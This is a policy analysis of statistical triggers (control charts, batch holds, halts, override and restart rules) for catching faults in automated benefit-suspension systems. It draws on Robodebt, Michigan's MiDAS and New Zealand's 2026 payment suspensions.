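A needless inquiry takes about 50 hours of staff time and delays nobody's suspension, so it does much less harm than a needless halt, and the agency can start an inquiry on weaker evidence. If the agency counts a needless inquiry as no worse than 20 wrong suspensions, the same rule puts the level for an inquiry at about 3 and the level for a halt at 6. Chance alone would start an inquiry about once a year and a halt about once in nine years. When a fault doubles the error rate, the chart passes 6 only about a week after it passes 3, so investigators would have to work fast to finish before the halt.

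Between the two levels, say at 5, the agency could issue only half of the proposed suspensions. This halves the harm from a fault without slowing its detection, because reviewers still read 100 files a week. The agency has to choose the half at random, because if managers hold back the doubtful cases, the reviewed files will make the software look more accurate than it is.

The more harm a decision can do, the more formal these steps should be. The EU's data protection supervisor advises that high-risk processing needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while lighter methods may be enough for low-risk uses (EDPS, 2026). A system that sends reminder letters might need only an inquiry level, but one that can stop someone's only income needs every step.

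A halt harms different people depending on which decisions it stops. If the agency stops issuing debts, the treasury gets its money later, and people who do owe money usually lose little by waiting. If it stops suspending payments, claimants keep their income, but some will have to repay part of it. If the same program also approves new claims and an official switches the whole program off, people with no income have to wait for their first payment. A halt should therefore stop only the adverse step, so engineers have to build a separate switch for that step in advance.

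### Holding the night's run

Benefit software often runs in nightly batches. The agency can compare each batch's size with the expected size before any letters go out, and hold the batch if its size falls outside the limits. This check is the only trigger described here that can stop a fault before it harms anyone.

Suppose the example agency's 800 weekly suspensions come from five nightly runs of about 160 each. If the nightly number varies by chance and with the week's shared files, as the weekly total does, its standard deviation is about 16, and the three-sigma limits are 111 and 209. A bad rule that adds 400 wrong suspensions a week adds 80 a night, so the first faulty run would contain about 240 suspensions and would exceed the upper limit about 19 times in 20. A weekly chart would also detect this fault, but only after 400 people had lost their payments.

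A needless hold does little harm if staff clear it within a day. It delays about 152 correct suspensions by one day each, roughly a seventieth of the total delay from a two-week halt. At the exchange rate used for H = 200, that is equivalent to about three wrong suspensions. The agency can therefore set much tighter limits for holds than for halts. Limits at two standard deviations would cause about twelve needless holds a year. But if a fault added 40 wrong suspensions a night, about 20 would get past the check before the first hold, compared with about 100 at three standard deviations.

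Small faults still don't trigger a hold. For example, a fault that adds 40 a week adds only eight a night, so the agency also needs the CUSUM. The agency should also hold a run that is too small, because half of the employers' file may be missing and the next run may then be twice as large.

To make holds possible, the software has to write its proposed suspensions to a list, and a separate program has to count them before releasing the list. If nobody has reviewed a held list by morning, it should stay held, because an automatic release at 6 a.m. would send out the suspensions the check was meant to stop.

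The White House budget office (OMB) and a committee that oversees pandemic spending (PRAC) already encourage American agencies to check payments in a similar way. Their joint *Payment Integrity Alert* urges agencies to find improper payments before sending the money, rather than trying to recover it afterwards. It recommends human review of outliers and periodic comparison of sampled payments with a historical baseline. The alert is not binding and is mainly meant to protect the government's money, although it repeatedly warns about unfair outcomes. Nothing technical prevents an agency from applying the same checks to its suspensions.

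### Notice as time to detect a fault

A notice period gives people time to reply and the agency time to detect faults. Suppose each suspension takes effect four weeks after the letter. With a halt at level 6, the CUSUM detects a doubling of the error rate within four weeks in about 86% of cases, and if the agency then cancels the pending suspensions, nobody loses a payment because of the fault. On average, the number of people who wrongly lose payments because of the fault falls from about 120 to about 11. This only works if reviewers sample the letters when they go out, because waiting until payments stop would use up the notice period.

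Notice does poorly by the measure used so far. Every week, it lets 760 people keep money they aren't entitled to for four more weeks, or 3,040 weeks in all. Even if everyone replied and every mistake came to light, it would prevent at most the usual 40 wrong suspensions a week. An agency that gives notice for this reason alone must therefore consider one wrong suspension at least as bad as 76 weeks of delay. By that standard, a needless two-week halt is as bad as at most 20 wrong suspensions, a tenth of the first figure. With notice in place, the best level for such a halt is about 5, since a detection delay of less than four weeks does no harm.

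Many agencies give notice because the law or fairness requires it, so the inference is weak. Still, one could fairly ask officials who say a halt would be too costly why they tolerate four weeks of delay in every case.

### Who may override a halt

Any analyst on duty should be able to halt decisions, but lifting a halt early, like rebasing, needs approval from someone who doesn't run the programme. The programme's managers will sometimes be right that an alarm is false, for instance if a new law took effect that week and nobody updated the expected value.

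US federal rules on AI contain a usable model for overrides. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), lets an agency's Chief AI Officer waive a safeguard for a specific system. The officer must determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this responsibility, must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary.

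A year is far too long for an override of a halt. At 40 extra wrong suspensions a week, a year-long override would affect about 2,080 people. An override should probably expire after a week, or cover only one batch, so that the official has to consider the latest review results before signing again.

The law firm DLA Piper recommends a two-person rule or escalation to senior management for high-stakes decisions, as well as recording overrides and analysing them for patterns. Its advice concerns people who override single decisions, but a similar record of overridden halts would be useful. If officials have overridden nine halts out of ten, the trigger is too sensitive if later reviews found nothing wrong, and the override is too easy if they found faults.

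### What to show before restarting

Even after two weeks, a halt should end only once the agency has shown what caused the signal, that the repaired software gives different results in the affected cases, and that people already harmed have had their payments restored. The agency can then run the repaired software on the held cases and have people check the results, without anyone losing money in the meantime.

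After halting the system on strong evidence that it was bad, the agency needs strong evidence that it is good enough before restarting it. Suppose the agency has people check 300 of the proposed suspensions, which takes about 150 hours, and restarts the system only if at most 21 (7%) are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 10% would pass about one time in 20, while one at the usual 5% would pass about 19 times in 20.

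A test of 100 files would be much less useful. To keep the same protection against a 10% error rate, the agency could allow only four errors, and a system with its usual 5% error rate would fail more than half the time.

Sometimes investigators find no cause. If the held cases pass the test, the alarm was probably due to chance and the agency can restart. If they fail, the agency should stay halted, even if the programme's managers are certain that nothing has changed. When it does restart, it can limit the damage from a mistake by starting at low volume, as HMRC did in 2026, and raising the limit on volume after each good set of reviews.

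### Splitting batches and other ways around a trigger

If the software holds any run of more than 209 suspensions, staff can send out 400 in a night by splitting them into two runs of 200. They might do this to get around the check, or just because smaller runs finish faster. The software should instead count suspensions where the system records them, across all runs that day. Staff who then sent 205 a night, just under the limit, would reach 1,025 by the end of the week and hit the weekly ceiling.

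Relabelling decisions to avoid a halt is harder to catch. An agency could call a suspension a "payment review", or have a clerk click "approve" on each one so that it no longer counts as automated. Triggers should therefore count what happens to the person, such as a payment that did not arrive, whatever the agency calls it.

Vought also exempts pilot programmes from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the safeguards still apply where practicable. Canada's federal rules are stricter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes pilots in the directive's scope if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

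The restart test is also open to abuse. A bad system with a one in 20 chance of passing on a single sample has about a 23% chance if staff can draw five samples and submit the best. Somebody outside the programme should draw the sample, and every sample drawn has to count.

### What current rules require

The Canadian, American and European rules all require some monitoring, and two of them can require an agency to stop using a system. None of the provisions described here sets a numerical trigger.

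The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintended results and check compliance with the law. It doesn't specify how often, and doesn't require departments to halt a system when the results are bad. A human has to make the final decision when the impact is high or very high. Higher-impact systems also need continuity plans in case they become unavailable, and these plans would be just as useful during a deliberate halt.

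The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that November, would have gone further by having departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. These clauses contained no thresholds either. The government amended the Directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the improvements.

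Memorandum M-25-21 comes closer to a duty to halt. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. Agencies must monitor these systems for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its context or its data. They must have a plan to discontinue a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop using one that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. Each agency decides what level is appropriate. The memorandum also calls for a fail-safe when practicable, and allows for cases where an automated safety mechanism has to act before a human can approve the action. That reasoning would also fit an automatic hold on a batch.

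Article 26 of the EU AI Act creates the clearest duty to suspend. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to consider that this use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. "Reason to consider" is a matter of judgement, with no numerical threshold. It is unclear whether a signal on a control chart would be enough, but an agency that had chosen its trigger level in advance would find it hard to argue that crossing that level was irrelevant.

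This duty does not apply yet. European Commission (2025) proposed changes to the Act in a package to simplify digital rules, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the changes had entered into force. The changes postpone the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, which include decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

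Many of the systems that raise debts and suspend payments may fall outside these rules. The US memorandum excludes software whose behaviour is defined only by human-written rules, and the EU Act is not meant to cover such software either. Canada's Directive covers rules-based systems, but the guide to its scope leaves out those that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt by statute. A human-written calculation that adds up earnings wrongly for everyone with two employers could therefore suspend thousands of payments without coming under any of the three.

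## What charts would have shown in documented failures

Australia, Michigan and New Zealand have each published counts from a system that wrongly raised debts, accused people of fraud or stopped their payments. No inquiry seems to have plotted any of these counts on a control chart. All the control limits, signal dates and standard deviations below were therefore calculated for this comparison, with hindsight about where to look.

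### Robodebt's planned surge

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the agency adjusts their payment. The Robodebt scheme divided a person's annual pay from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services then invited people to rebut any difference and demanded repayment if they failed.

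Averaging is harmless for someone with the same pay all year. But suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then claims benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaged over the year, the student's pay is A$500 a fortnight, so the software adds A$500 of supposedly unreported earnings to each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The total is A$6,500 that the student did not earn in that period.

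Before automation, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year (barnoldlaw 2023, a legal blog), choosing those that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notifications a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A file review is not quite the same as a notification, but the difference, about fiftyfold, is large enough for a rough comparison.

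The old pace averaged 385 files a week, and chance alone would have kept the count between about 326 and 444. Staff holidays and budget targets must have moved it more than that. But even if the standard deviation had been half the average, the upper limit would have been about 960, less than 5% of the volume in late 2016. The weekly figures don't seem to be public, so it isn't possible to say exactly when a chart would have signalled. It would have done so by the last months of 2016, soon after the online platform opened in September, and possibly during the pilots of 2015.

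Officials would have taken the signal as a sign that their plan was working. A Cabinet committee had approved the scheme as a budget measure in March 2015. Later budgets expanded it, according to the catalogue entry for the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. An analyst could have properly rebased the chart, because the increase was expected and had a known cause and date. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, lists four successive names for the programme up to late 2019. A new chart for each name would have had income averaging in its baseline from the start.

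Charting volume against a forecast would have been no better, because a surge that matches its forecast gives no signal. The department could have tested income averaging on its old manual reviews, in which officers often asked the person and the employer for more information. Where those files recorded fortnightly pay, the department could have averaged the annual figure and counted how often the resulting debt differed from the officer's figure. Officers had picked those files because they suspected an overpayment, so the test would probably have made averaging look more accurate than it was. It would still have shown errors in people's fortnightly earnings before the department sent the first automated letter.

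### Tribunal decisions that nobody charted

Some officials knew of the legal problem from the start. Kyrou (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that in-house lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. At the time of writing, Kyrou was president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015.

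More warnings followed the rollout. *The Shakedown State* (Eubanks, 2022) describes how a whistleblower inside the benefits agency told The Guardian in December 2016 that the system was fatally flawed. In March 2017, Professor Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaged pay could not prove a debt. Kyrou, citing the Royal Commission, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it.

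The computer society ACS puts the number of people who received debt notices at 526,000, so the 431 tribunal decisions amount to about one for every 1,200 people. A retrospective chart of these decisions per debt would have stayed close to zero throughout. However, 79% of the tribunal decisions that took a view on averaging went against it.

Early totals for all benefit debts were also hard to interpret. *Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, reports that the tribunal set aside 960 decisions and varied 132 out of 2,699 appeals, an overturn rate of about 40%, and that the number of its decisions rose steadily from January, apparently of 2017. But the count includes debts unrelated to averaging, and the tribunal could also set a debt aside because repaying it would cause serious hardship. Nobody could set control limits without the overturn rate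 for earlier years.

Rulings that the method itself is unlawful have an expected count of zero, so the first one should have been treated as a signal. By that rule, a chart would have signalled in 2016, when Kyrou's count begins, or in March 2017 if the department had waited for Carney's reasoned decision. The Solicitor-General's advice that aspects of averaging were unlawful came 30 months after Carney's decision.

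The department answered that tribunal members disagreed. If averaging had been lawful and one member in ten had mistakenly rejected it, four rejections in the first five decisions would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. A pattern like that would have been a strong reason to ask a court, although counting decisions can't settle a question of law.

The department's lawyers advised against challenging one decision in May 2018 because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The decisions were unpublished, and Kyrou reports that nobody told the department's Secretary about them. The official who ran internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A chart seems unlikely to have received more attention in the same offices.

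The department paused the scheme once, in January 2017, after heavy public criticism, to fix problems people had with the rollout. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either official, and concluded that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

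An automatic halt in late 2016 would have come only weeks before the real one, and might also have been followed by a restart. To prevent the restart, an independent reviewer would have had to check whether each sampled debt was based on evidence of the person's earnings in the relevant fortnight. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates the end of debts based solely on averaging to November 2019. By Eubanks's count, the government later promised to repay 381,000 debts.

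### MiDAS, wrong from launch

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million software system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide fraud cases. The system followed logic trees in which certain multiple-choice answers or failure to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

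Metro Times reports that the agency saw an immediate spike in fraud cases and had established nearly 27,000 by the following year. A pre-launch count doesn't seem to be public, so nobody can calculate how far the new figures were outside the old limits. The word "spike" suggests that a weekly chart would have signalled within the first few weeks.

Officials would have had two reasonable explanations for the rise in fraud findings. First, the old count was too low to be a sound baseline. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that, before MiDAS launched, the state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years. Second, the agency also used MiDAS to review six years of earlier claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's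 *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Checking those six years as well as the current one could raise the number of findings sevenfold even if every finding were correct.

A chart based on the system's own history would have been even less likely to signal a problem. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud cases from late 2013 to mid-2015, or about 560 a week. If the 27,000 cases cover one year, the pace that year was about 520 a week. On a retrospective chart with an expected value of 560, limits that allow only for chance would be about 490 and 630, so 520 would not have triggered a signal.

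The later reviews measured how many findings were wrong:

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All cases in the final review, where nobody had appealed | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The third combines the total in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) with the reversals in Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The 93% error rate applies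 only to the cases that software decided alone, although Carr gives it as the rate for the whole system.

An absolute standard would have revealed the problem with very little data. Suppose the agency had decided in advance that at most 10% of fraud findings could be wrong, and had asked people to check ten of the fully automated ones in the first week. Five or more errors would turn up in about one in 600 such samples if the true error rate were 10%, but would be almost certain if it were 93%. By this retrospective calculation, the signal would have come in October 2013, about 22 months before the agency stopped deciding cases automatically. During those months, the software alone wrongly accused people about 220 times a week on average.

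This assumes that the reviewers would have recognised the errors, which is doubtful for the cases with staff involvement. The agency attributed 72% of those reversals to its practice of averaging a person's wages over a quarter and concluding from the average that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit. Robodebt involved much the same mistake. The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice only later, so a reviewer who followed agency policy in 2013 would have approved it. Without those reversals, the share reversed falls from 47.5% to about 13%. If seven errors in a sample of 20 files triggered a halt, an error rate of 47.5% would cause one nine times in ten, and a rate of 13% about once in a hundred.

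The 47.5% may also overstate the error rate, because the agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people in those cases may have been overpaid, although the agency could not prove it.

Appeal results were a strong signal of error. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), citing the state's audits, reports that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. The final review found that 70% of findings against people who had not appealed were also wrong or impossible to support.

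The results came slowly, however. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), one man received his notices in December 2014, protested in time, and still lost his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void after 43 weeks. Another man missed a finding from July 2014 because the agency had sent notice to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency took until November to reverse the finding. Both reversals came after the agency had stopped making automatic decisions, so a chart of completed reversals would have included neither case while the software was still running.

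The backlog of appeals was a poor substitute because MiDAS could not have been the only cause of its growth. According to FOX 17 (2016), a graph in the state's audit shows the backlog growing from June 2013, before MiDAS started, to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described by GovTech indicate that a major data-import fault often caused the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. The records also suggest that officials should have known of the problem more than a year before August 2015. A chart could have tracked the number of fraud findings issued while required documents were missing, which should have been zero.

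The agency wanted to find more fraud, so it could have explained away a signal showing a rise in volume. Nine wrong accusations in a sample of ten would have been much harder to defend, particularly if the reviewers had put the results in writing.

### New Zealand's forecast

New Zealand's 2026 failure is a more favourable case for control charts, because the Ministry of Social Development had made forecasts and the suspensions were plainly a mistake. A law in force from 2 March requires the ministry to check the circumstances of about 330,000 people a year. If someone doesn't return the form in time, the ministry suspends their assistance.

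The ministry expected about one-third of replies to report a change in circumstances. The true share was around 80%, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written summary of the review, describes the same figures as the shares that staff needed to assess. Either way, staff had to assess about 800 of every 1,000 replies, when the plan allowed for 333.

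If the forecast had been right, the number of changes in 100 replies would have had a standard deviation of √(100 × ⅓ × ⅔), or 4.7. This table shows how quickly a retrospective chart would have contradicted it, assuming that early replies resembled later ones:

| Forms returned | Changes forecast | Changes at the actual rate | Standard deviations above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 8 | 3.1 |
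| 20 | 6.7 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 80 | 9.9 |

Early replies may be unusual, since people with something to report might answer sooner. But even if the ministry had expected two-thirds of the first 100 forms to report a change, 80 would still have been 2.8 standard deviations above that. By September the ministry had carried out about 137,000 reviews, or roughly 5,000 a week, so the first 100 replies probably arrived in March. The backlog lasted until mid-August.

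The ministry also expected most people to reply online, but only about 46% did. A sample of 100 forms could not have shown that this forecast was wrong, because 46 is less than one standard deviation below 50. The other assumption was wrong by enough to be obvious from a single day's post.

After a system update, the ministry's email alerts also failed to reach people who had new online letters. The size of the drop is unclear, but if all the alerts had stopped, a chart of alerts per online letter would have signalled on the day of the update. That signal would have mattered because the scheme suspends people who fail to reply.

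A signal in March could well have changed the outcome. The ministry had no reason to want the suspensions, and it could have moved staff to the work, sent the forms out more slowly, or stopped suspending anyone whose reply was waiting. It eventually added resources, but extra staff may have been hard to find in March, since the Public Service Association, a union, blamed job cuts for the errors. The other two options required fewer people, although the annual total set by law limited how much the ministry could slow down sending the forms.

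### The payment that should have continued

The other New Zealand fault came from an omission in legislation and involved no forecast. People on a state or veteran's pension should have kept their Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement for heating costs, even if they missed the deadline for the form. The ministry had left out the necessary clause, so its system suspended the payment along with the rest.

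A staff member asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. Senior leaders learned the full extent on 13 August, 15 weeks later. News Wire reports that staff and claimants kept asking about the suspensions during those weeks, some through Members of Parliament, and were told each time that the system was working as the law required. The review called that answer "technically correct". The ministry now counts 16,270 people affected, up from 14,862 in August. If the suspensions were spread evenly over the 15 weeks, more than 1,000 people lost the payment each week.

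In retrospect, the expected count of these suspensions was zero, so the first one, at the end of April, should have been a signal. But somebody would have had to put the event on the list beforehand. The ministry had assumed that the payment was safe, and a check for legal compliance would have found nothing wrong. The list therefore has to include what officials intend as well as what the law requires.

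People affected by the backlog were harder to count. They had returned their forms, but the ministry suspended their payments because nobody had processed the replies. There should also be no suspensions of this kind, but the ministry could not readily separate them from the others. It had to read 51,000 files one by one to identify 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary assistance. Even at ten minutes a file, that would take 8,500 hours. If the software had recorded each form's arrival date in a field that the suspension rule could read, one query could have counted these people every morning, and the rule could have used the same field to avoid suspending their payments.

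### Legality, and managers who ignore signals

The main criticism of control charts here is that they detect change, while the worst failures concern whether the decisions were lawful. A chart of Robodebt's volume could not have distinguished unlawful debts from a successful campaign against real overpayments. Managers can also ignore any signal, and in all three failures somebody received warnings and did not act on them.

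In the three cases, absolute standards, forecasts and outside publication would only partly have supplied what a chart of past rates lacks. A review of ten files would have exposed MiDAS's automated findings, but reviewers catch only what they recognise as errors. Michigan's staff would have approved the averaged wages, and Australian staff following their department's policy would have approved averaged pay. The definition of an error therefore has to come from outside the programme, ideally from a tribunal or from lawyers who don't report to its managers.

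Forecasts are most useful in the New Zealand case, where the ministry had committed itself to a number that the first forms could have shown to be wrong. They are easier to manipulate where officials want a large result, since a manager can forecast a surge. The New Zealand review recommends that someone independent challenge the ministry's workload forecasts, which would help against both manipulation and honest mistakes.

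Publicity alone did not stop Robodebt, which continued for almost three years after the press began to attack it. But the press had complaints and volumes to report, while the tribunal's reasoning stayed in unpublished decisions. Kyrou describes a bill, then before Parliament, that would require the tribunal's successor to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers. He believed that under such rules the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. He was defending reforms to his own institution, and he acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* recommends that all agencies whose decisions go to the tribunal learn from its rulings, which takes few resources but depends on their willingness.

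In Michigan, publication seems to have had more effect. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, a congressman called for a review of every remaining case, and in August 2017 the agency announced that it had completed the review, with more than $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)). The agency may have intended to finish the review anyway. Either way, publishing the figure helped people get their money back, but the accusations had ended 16 months earlier, so it came too late to prevent them.

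The objection about managers is harder to answer for Robodebt than for New Zealand. New Zealand's senior leaders apologised and restored the payments within weeks of learning the extent of the problem, so a rule that sent the first signal straight to them might have saved most of the 15 weeks. Robodebt's Secretary did not hear of the adverse rulings either, and the same rule would at least have prevented the Secretary from pleading ignorance. But the department had already paused the scheme once and restarted it, and some officials had known about the legal advice since 2014. Only someone with access to that advice and the power to keep the scheme halted could have stopped it in 2017.
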